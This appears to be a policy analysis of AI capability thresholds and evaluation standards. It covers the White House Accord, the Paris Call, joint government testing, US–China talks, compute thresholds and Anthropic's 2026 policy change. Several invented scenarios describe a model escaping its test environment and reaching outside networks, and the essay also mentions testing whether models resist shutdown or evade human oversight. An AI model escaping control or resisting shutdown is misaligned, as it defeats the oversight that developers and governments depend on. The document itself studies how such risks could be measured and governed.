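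Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 states that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that it had not crossed CB-2, the upper level. Both can be true because significant help with an existing weapon is different from help with a new and far more destructive one. A reader told only that CB-2 was not crossed would not learn that the model could give attackers significant help.

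For comparing two companies' models, a test run on both is more useful than the labels. AISI's simulated attacks are such a test for hacking.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six chief executives or presidents of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is one page long and is not enforceable in court.

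The companies agreed to four layers of control. They monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of the layers sets a capability level at which a company must do more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

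The auditor assesses whether a company's controls do what the company intends them to do. If Northlight intends its monitoring to catch any attempt by Osprey to leave its test environment, while a rival intends only to catch successful escapes, both companies can pass their audits.

On 3 December, the signatories set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditor and forming the internal team. The board committee should meet by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that they also committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by then. These standards could become a common minimum, but the word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own.

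It is slightly odd that the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. That gives an auditor time to ask for standards precise enough to check, if it can risk displeasing the company.

The accord could become more specific, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The text also leaves open the possibility that laws or regulations might later adopt the measures. If the companies chose one hacking test and one way of scoring it, regulators could use the results without having to design a test first, and the companies would have written the first draft of the rules that later bind them.

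### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

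OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both this text and the White House Accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House ceremony without signing, and Microsoft then signed in Paris. The first step in working out what a company has promised is therefore to check which text it signed.

The Paris Call goes further on measurement than the accord does. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), it provides for a shared risk assessment framework, with common technical criteria for comparing safety across models. Developers are to support independent evaluation and disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that results without sensitive content would go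 into a public directory.

If the criteria are specific, the directory could be very useful even without a common cut-off. An entry might record that Osprey finished 40 of 100 runs of a named attack, using a named harness. Canada could accept that result and Finland could reject it, and both would know that they disagreed about risk rather than about the measurement. The directory's usefulness would depend heavily on who decides which results are sensitive, since a developer or a government might want to withhold a high score on a hacking test.

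CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complains that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. The French presidency's announcement supports this, because it gives no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's article also notes that the Call sets no shared risk limits. Penalties would not fix this separate weakness, because a government could punish a company for lacking a way to shut its model down, which the Call asks for, but not for exceeding a limit that the text never sets.

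The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country signed the text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and wants to advance international AI standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with a common test if each state remains free to decide how to act on the results.

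### What ministers intended in Seoul

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. They planned to agree on when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without suitable safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions help with building biological and chemical weapons, and the newsletter article *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* gives the ability to evade human oversight as another capability the thresholds could cover.

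The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was supposed to define these thresholds, but TVC News wrote that it "went the other way". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", which mostly meant getting people to use AI. Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, and the UK declined to sign the final declaration, partly because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

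The ministers' plan was hard to carry out even with enough political will, because they wanted to agree on a level of danger before their experts had agreed on how to measure it. A threshold for "meaningful help with a biological weapon" would have suited everyone in Seoul, but it would have left each country free to interpret it, as the hypothetical Tier A does.

### Joint tests by government institutes

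The technical work went on separately. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul saying their publicly backed research institutes would seek "complementarity and interoperability" in AI safety work. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and began testing models together.

In the first exercise, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They examined its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it added claims that weren't in a text it had to rely on. The institutes chose these harmless subjects to practise working together. Their main finding was that small differences in how they ran a test, or in how they had optimised the model for their computers, could affect the result.

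The institutes tested the same model and wanted to agree, and nobody stood to lose money if the score was high. If their results still differed, those of two companies with competing products and separately written tests will differ more, which matters for any treaty that sets a numerical threshold.

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also compared people's judgements of the answers with an AI model's, and concluded that people still needed to check the automated scores. Countries that use the same questions are therefore not running the same test if one marks the answers by hand and another uses software.

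In 2025, a third exercise moved on to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes were again more interested in how to test the models than in ranking them. None of the three exercises set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

The US and British institutes had already tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in the autumn of 2024. To test its hacking ability, the US institute used a set of 40 public exercises, and the British one used its own mix of public and private exercises. The new model scored slightly below the best comparison model on the American set but above it on one group of the British exercises. A rule covering any model that beats the previous best would therefore have covered this one based on that British group, but not based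 on the American set.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have no common text on testing, but they have begun to discuss one. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was scheduled for November at the latest, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

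Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader plan on 10 November. He expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public accounts of the result differ in emphasis:

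- Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).
- The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).
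- Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).
- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without explaining what they would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

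None of these accounts mentions an agreement to share test methods. Officials may still be working on one, since technical exchanges don't need a presidential announcement. But no public evidence yet confirms Bessent's expectation of 10 November.

The alert thresholds for the incident channel are also unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the summit that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sources quoted by VOA (2026) said the channel was not yet operating and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

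Suppose the US reports any model that escapes from a test environment, while China reports only escapes that do damage. A Chinese model then escapes and spends a day on outside networks but does no damage. China sends no alert because its rule doesn't require one. American officials who later detect the activity may conclude that China is hiding an attack. The channel is meant to prevent such misunderstandings, so the two governments need a common definition of a serious incident even if they never agree on which models are dangerous.

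### What a common standard needs

Two signatories apply one standard if they would reach the same verdict on the same model, apart from chance. The simplest way to achieve this is to share everything that affects the verdict:

- the construct, which is the ability that the test is meant to measure
- the tasks
- the harness, including the token budget and whether the model's safeguards are on
- the scoring rule
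- the cut-off

They also need enough runs, because two laboratories with identical tests and ten runs each will often disagree about a model near the cut-off.

In an invented example, Northlight and a cloud company called Southmere commit in a signed declaration not to offer any model that "can carry out serious cyberattacks". Northlight developed the model Osprey, and Southmere wants to sell access to it. Each company tests the same version.

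| | Northlight | Southmere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | Completing a whole attack | Solving separate hacking problems |
| Tasks | One 32-step simulated attack, run 100 times | 100 short exercises, run once each |
| Harness | Specialised tools, 100 million tokens per run | Basic tools, 2.5 million tokens per exercise |
| Scoring rule | Only finished attacks count | Each solved exercise counts |
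| Result | 40% | 70% |
| Cut-off | 50% | 80% |
| Report | Below threshold | Below threshold |

Each company's verdict depends on a choice that the declaration left open, though both reports are honest and a journalist could reasonably write that two companies had independently found Osprey to be safe. Suppose Osprey completes an average of 23 of the 32 steps. If Northlight gave credit for each completed step, the score would be 72%, well above its cut-off. If Southmere ran its exercises with Northlight's tools and token budget, Osprey might solve 86 of them and exceed the 80% cut-off.

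The cut-offs are misleading too. A lower cut-off is stricter if the tests are equally hard, but finishing 50% of Northlight's long attacks may be much harder than solving 80% of Southmere's short exercises. Nobody can tell which company is stricter without testing several models both ways.

If both companies used a 50% cut-off but changed nothing else, the result would be worse than keeping their current cut-offs. Osprey would be below the threshold at Northlight and above it at Southmere, even though the text would appear to set a single standard.

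### Converting one test into another

Signatories can keep different tests if they can show how the results correspond. A doctor can use either Fahrenheit or Celsius, for example, because both scales measure temperature and a fixed formula converts one to the other. To find out whether two hacking tests are related as reliably, evaluators would run both on a range of models and compare the scores.

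Osprey solved 70% of Southmere's exercises and finished 40% of Northlight's attacks. If other models that solve about 70% also finish about 40%, the evaluators can start to work out a conversion between the two scores. If another model solves 70% but finishes only 5%, perhaps because it loses track of its plan during long tasks, then the tests measure partly different abilities and no formula can convert one score into the other.

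A threshold doesn't require a full conversion between two tests' scores, as long as both tests put each model on the same side of it. But a high rate of agreement can be misleading if most of the models tested are far from the threshold. Suppose evaluators run both tests on 20 models and get the same verdict on 18, or 90%. If 15 of the 20 were so weak that any test would have put them below the threshold, the tests agreed on only 3 of the 5 models near it. That is 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

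A conversion between tests can also become inaccurate, because evaluators establish it with existing models, and a new model trained with a different method may be unusually good at one of the tests. Companies could cause this by training their models for the test that their own government uses. Signatories would need to recheck the conversion with each new generation of models, which would take almost as much work as giving every model the same test.

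Most of the texts discussed here meet none of these conditions. The Seoul commitments and the accord let each company decide every item in the list. The EU code requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office should at least be able to see the items. The Paris Call could supply common tasks and scoring if its technical criteria are detailed enough, but each signatory would still set its own cut-off.

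### Sharing a standard while keeping the test secret

An ally that wanted to apply the same standard as the classified US cyber test has several options, none of them fully satisfactory.

The US could give the test to allied governments whose officials have the right clearances. Britain, for example, already exchanges intelligence with the NSA. The two countries could then run the same exercises in the same harness and reach comparable verdicts. But sharing the test with each additional government makes a leak more likely, and companies in a country without the test would still not know the standard.

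Alternatively, an allied government could send a model to the US, and the NSA would answer only "covered" or "not covered". This would preserve the secret, but the ally would have to trust the answer, and its developers might refuse to hand an unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency.

An ally with its own test can partly check the secret one. Suppose AISI has ranked ten models by how well they hack, and the NSA agrees to disclose which of them it designates. If it designates exactly the top four, the two tests probably measure much the same ability. There are 210 ways to choose four models from ten, so a secret test unrelated to AISI's would pick those four by chance only once in 210 times. Britain would also learn that the US cut-off lies roughly between the fourth and fifth models on AISI's scale.

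If the NSA instead designated the first, second, sixth and ninth models, at least one of the tests would be detecting something the other missed. Experts from the two agencies could then discuss why, without necessarily exchanging the exercises. The US would want to do this only with governments it trusts to know its approximate cut-off.

China is unlikely to be one of them on hacking. On 20 November, the day after the summit, Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. A government that suspects another of enabling attacks won't tell it which of its own networks it tests models against. It could still share general advice, such as how many times to run a test and how to detect cheating, which the phrase "best practices" would cover.

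Tests for loss of control are a more promising subject. Each government wants its own models to obey it, and neither gains if a model in the other country escapes from its developers. Testing whether a model resists being shut down requires no information about a real power grid. But testing whether a model can break out of a secure environment is partly a test of hacking, so the two governments would still have to leave some things out.

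A state can therefore share a standard with a few allies while keeping the test secret, and those allies can partly verify that the standard matches their own. Companies and the public can't verify this, which is a serious limitation for a text that private companies have signed.

### Whether thresholds should be the same

The best reason for uniform thresholds is that dangerous models can cause harm across borders. A criminal turned away by five companies can still get help from a sixth that is less careful. If a model can help someone start a pandemic, a low threshold in Finland does little to protect Finns when a company elsewhere releases a model with the same ability under a high threshold. Everyone's protection depends heavily on the most lenient signatory, or on a company that signed nothing.

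A single standard also makes promises easier to check. Customers and regulators can see which company has crossed a threshold, and a company can't gain a commercial advantage by interpreting the text more leniently than its competitors do.

Institutes that all use the same test also share its errors. If the test harness handles long tasks badly, every institute will underestimate the same models, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Using different tests can expose such mistakes. If two tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time, whereas running the same flawed test twice may still miss it 20% of the time.

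Using both tests also delays more harmless models. If each test wrongly flags 15% of them, and a flag from either is enough to delay a release, about 28% will be delayed. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because evaluators read the same papers and borrow each other's tasks, so the true share of missed models would lie between 4% and 20%.

This argument supports testing one model in several ways, not the present arrangement, in which each company has its own threshold and mostly applies it to its own models. OpenAI's test won't reveal an error in Anthropic's test unless OpenAI, or someone else with the same test, can examine Anthropic's model. Without that access, different thresholds make the companies harder to compare and give no model a second check.

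Differences between countries are easier to defend when either the harm or the government's response is local. A country whose water companies run old, unprotected software has good reason to worry about a hacking model that would be too weak to concern a country with modern systems. It might restrict which of its own businesses can use such a model, or warn its utilities earlier. Takaichi's point about different approaches makes sense for decisions like these, but less sense for the decision to release a model worldwide.

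Signatories could agree on how to measure capabilities and let each state set the cut-offs for local decisions. Every developer would run a small set of common tests, with the harness, budget and scoring rule fixed, and publish the results where that is safe. An evaluator that the developer didn't choose would add at least one test of its own. For the few abilities that could cause a disaster across borders, the signatories would also need to agree on a maximum cut-off.

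Shared tests would need more upkeep than separate ones. Once dozens of companies and governments rely on the same tests, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models for them, and the signatories would have to agree on every replacement.

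## How thresholds go out of date and who may change them

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations reflects the models of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

People who want to change the threshold disagree about the direction. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, as Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep the law focused on the most advanced models, and lowering it makes sense if the aim is to guard against a particular danger.

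### The same ability for less compute

Better training methods and data reduce the compute that a developer needs for a given ability. If the need falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today / g^t

Suppose a model that can finish a simulated cyberattack takes 10^25 operations to train today. If the number of operations needed fell threefold each year, training the same model in two years would take about 1.1 × 10^24. If it fell sixfold each year, training would take about 2.8 × 10^23. On the chips that Northlight used for Heron, training time would drop from two weeks to 39 hours in the first case and just under 10 hours in the second. The model would be as dangerous as before, but the EU would no longer presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

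Nobody knows g with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, cites studies that suggest a factor of 3 a year but can't rule out values from 2 to 6. At the upper end, it says, models could match today's capabilities with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute by 2030. That range looks low, because four years of sixfold gains would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300.

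Researchers get different answers partly because they measure differently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much ability rises with compute among Llama models of the same generation, which Meta trained in the same way. They then attributed the frontier progress that compute did not explain to better methods. Their estimates were factors of 4 and 5 from two of the three Llama generations, and 20 from the third.

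MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, which gives a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5, but the main estimate is of the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

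Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists published estimates from about 1.1 to 300. It attributes this range to scarce data, since outsiders often don't know a model's training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend.

| Source | Best estimate of g | Range | Compute needed after two years for an ability that takes 10^25 today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
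| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3 | 2 to 6 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new designs. Switching from an LSTM, an older language model design, to a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed to reach a modest level of performance by a factor of 7.9 and a more demanding level by a factor of 29. Most of the other improvements they tested gave a small gain that didn't grow with scale.

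If the largest training runs benefit most, a group with few chips will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. A regulator that lowered its threshold at the rate seen among leading developers might then lower it too far. The evidence that the largest runs benefit most is thin, though, because Gundlach and colleagues used very small models and, as Epoch AI points out, extrapolated their results over five orders of magnitude.

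### Ability gained after training

A finished model can also improve without another large training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They estimated that getting the same improvement from a larger training run would have taken more than 5 times as much training compute for most techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

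Suppose Northlight trains the cheaper version of Heron with 9 × 10^24 operations, then uses 1% more compute to teach it to use hacking tools. The total is about 9.1 × 10^24 operations, still below the EU threshold. If the tools improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, Heron now performs like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the threshold.

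Letting a model work longer on each task can have a similar effect. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 once it has 10,000 times as much computation during use. Many current techniques stop helping well before that 10,000-fold increase. As a possible remedy, the essay suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

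AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete cyber tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases that length to roughly 14 hours. But on a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

AISI also notes that more people can afford large token budgets as the price of tokens falls. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a criminal with $60 can buy 6 million. If the price falls threefold each year, the same $60 buys 54 million two years later. A model could therefore become more dangerous in practice even if nobody changed it. A threshold rule could account for this by setting the test budget in dollars instead of tokens.

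The token budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in cyber ability is about 60% steeper when AISI allows 50 million tokens per task. An EU code signatory that tests with small budgets may therefore expect to reach its next tier later than it will.

### When every model passes the test

A threshold based on test results can go out of date when the test becomes too easy, which researchers call saturation. For example, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

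The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch AI replaced it in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the solvable problems.

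A cut-off can remain useful after models saturate the benchmark. A law covering any model that solved half of Tier 4 would have covered none at launch and would now cover GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%. That law would still work if 50% was the right level.

Saturated benchmarks cause difficulty when a rule has to distinguish between very capable models. The EU code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, and a test cannot define one if the model already solves every task. Saturation also weakens the code's rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. If the reference model already scores 100% on the benchmarks, a more capable successor cannot score higher.

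Tests of dangerous abilities have also begun to saturate. The longest task in AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks would take a human 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 complete the longest tasks nearly every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. The results therefore can't show how quickly the two models' reliability falls on tasks longer than these.

Ho and colleagues describe the link between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

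score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If a is 4, an arbitrary value, adding half a unit of capability raises that score to 88%. But if C starts one unit above D, the same gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models take almost a year to gain half a unit, and that gain would be hard to notice on a saturated test.

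This curve places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A law could set its threshold on such a scale and keep it when evaluators replace an old benchmark. However, a single score can hide an unusual strength, so a model that was exceptional only at hacking might stay below the threshold. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images. The scores also depend on which benchmarks evaluators include, and adding one could move a model across the threshold.

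### Four procedures for changing a threshold

Some of these problems require a new number and others a new test. The table shows who can make such changes.

| | EU compute threshold | California's definition of covered developers | Classified US test | A company's own thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block the change | The Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | Federal agencies, with the NSA Director making the determination | The company |
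| How fast | Three to six months for objections, after drafting | Yearly recommendations, then a bill | No public timetable | Whenever it likes |
| Who is consulted | Experts from each member state | Academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies | Other federal officials | Whomever the company chooses |
| Is the change visible? | Yes, as published law | Yes, as a report and a bill | Not necessarily | Yes, if it falls under the disclosure rules of SB 53; the EU code requires notice to the AI Office |

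The Commission changes its threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a new vote on the whole text. Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. It mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

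Ordinary legislation is slower. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. A set of amendments was proposed on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and entered into force a little over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The Act's text from that day still set the threshold at 10^25.

The Commission could therefore have changed the number by now, but it is still deciding what to do. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). An outdated number matters even though it creates only a presumption. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects the AI Office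 to rely heavily on the number because the office has scarce resources and the number provides a definite cut-off.

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers by 1 January 2027, and every year after. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are much the same criteria as in the 2025 California report. The review doesn't cover the capability thresholds that developers write.

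The department can't change the definitions itself. A bill passed by the legislature in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 by then.

US agencies can act much faster, because Executive Order 14409 directs them to "maintain" the classified process but sets no public procedure for revising it. They could replace a saturated exercise in a day without asking Congress. But if the NSA told Northlight in March that Osprey wasn't covered, and in June that a slightly improved version was, Northlight couldn't tell whether the improvement had made the difference or the agencies had changed the test.

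### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Companies can change any part of their own frameworks, including what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

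Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model reached a weapons threshold before its safeguards were ready. It may now continue in that situation if a rival is close behind. Someone who compared only the capability levels in the two versions would miss this change.

The new rule is defensible because, if one careful company stops and the others continue, people may get the same dangerous ability from a less careful developer a few months later. But the pledge was most valuable when competition made it hard to keep. Under the new rule, Anthropic is least likely to pause when several companies are about to have dangerous models, which is also when a pause by all of them would help most.

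The change was public, and journalists reported it the same month. Under the policy's previous amendment procedure, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. No regulator had to agree to them. SB 53's duty to justify material changes doesn't cover voluntary promises outside the framework the law requires.

### Automatic updates and stable rules

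Article 51(3) contains no formula for updating the threshold, as Ansari points out. Suppose the EU added one that divided the threshold by three every January. After two years it would be 1.1 × 10^24 operations. If efficiency had actually improved sixfold each year, the dangerous ability would take only 2.8 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold would be four times too high. If efficiency had improved 1.5-fold each year, the ability would still take 4.4 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold would be four times too low.

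The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, but it may not if AI systems speed up AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, this feedback made progress accelerate by itself in 49% of cases, even with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. Tadepalli cautions that 49% isn't the probability that this will happen. The rate of efficiency gains was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the result.

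*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less training compute than any before it. If the previous best was 10^25 FLOP and a new model needed only 4 × 10^24, the threshold would become 4 × 10^24. Regulators would be relying on a measurement instead of a forecast, but the model that prompted the change would already have fallen below the old threshold. They would also need unsaturated tests and an accurate figure for the model's training compute.

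Northlight can plan around a threshold that changes on a known schedule, so the conflict Bertuzzi describes between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable is smaller than it seems. A sudden change is much worse for the company. If the EU lowered the threshold to 4 × 10^24 FLOP while Northlight was training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, Northlight would have to write a safety framework at short notice. The EU could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to training runs that start at least six months after the change, though some developers would then hurry to start before the deadline.

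Another option is to trigger reviews automatically but let officials set the threshold. For example, whenever a model reached a reference score with less than half the threshold compute, the Commission might have three months to publish a decision on whether to change the threshold. It could keep the threshold, but it would have to publish its reasons.

### A fixed level of danger or the current frontier

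The compute used to train the most advanced models doubles roughly every six months, according to Ansari. A threshold that kept pace with these models would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. A threshold tied to a fixed ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period if the compute needed for that ability fell by a factor of three each year. The first threshold would then be 144 times the second, so a regulator has to decide whether to track the most advanced models or a fixed ability before it can judge whether 10^25 is too high or too low.

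If the compute threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Some of these models might not be subject to the systemic-risk duties, but a class that large would be hard to reconcile with the drafting chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers.

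A relative threshold keeps the class small, which helps a regulator with few evaluators. It also directs their attention to the newest models, where unknown dangers are most likely to appear. But a model can leave the class without becoming any safer. If Osprey could help someone make a biological weapon in 2027, it could still do so in 2029, when dozens of better models existed and many more companies could afford to train one as capable.

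Comparing each model only with its predecessor has a similar weakness. If five successive models each give an attacker 20% more help than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth model gives about 2.5 times as much help as the model before the first. The EU code limits this problem by restricting which reference models a company may use.

A threshold fixed at one level of ability avoids these problems but is hard to maintain using compute. *The Closing Window* warns that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before that, a compute threshold lowered to track the same ability would cover universities and small firms whose models do nothing dangerous. The danger from a given ability can also change. For example, a model that exploits old software flaws becomes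 less useful to criminals as companies fix those flaws.

A law could use both kinds of threshold for different duties. It could require thorough testing of models near the frontier, and safeguards for any model with a specified dangerous ability. Northlight could then stop the thorough testing once Osprey had fallen well behind the frontier, but it would have to keep the safeguards as long as Osprey could still cause the harm.
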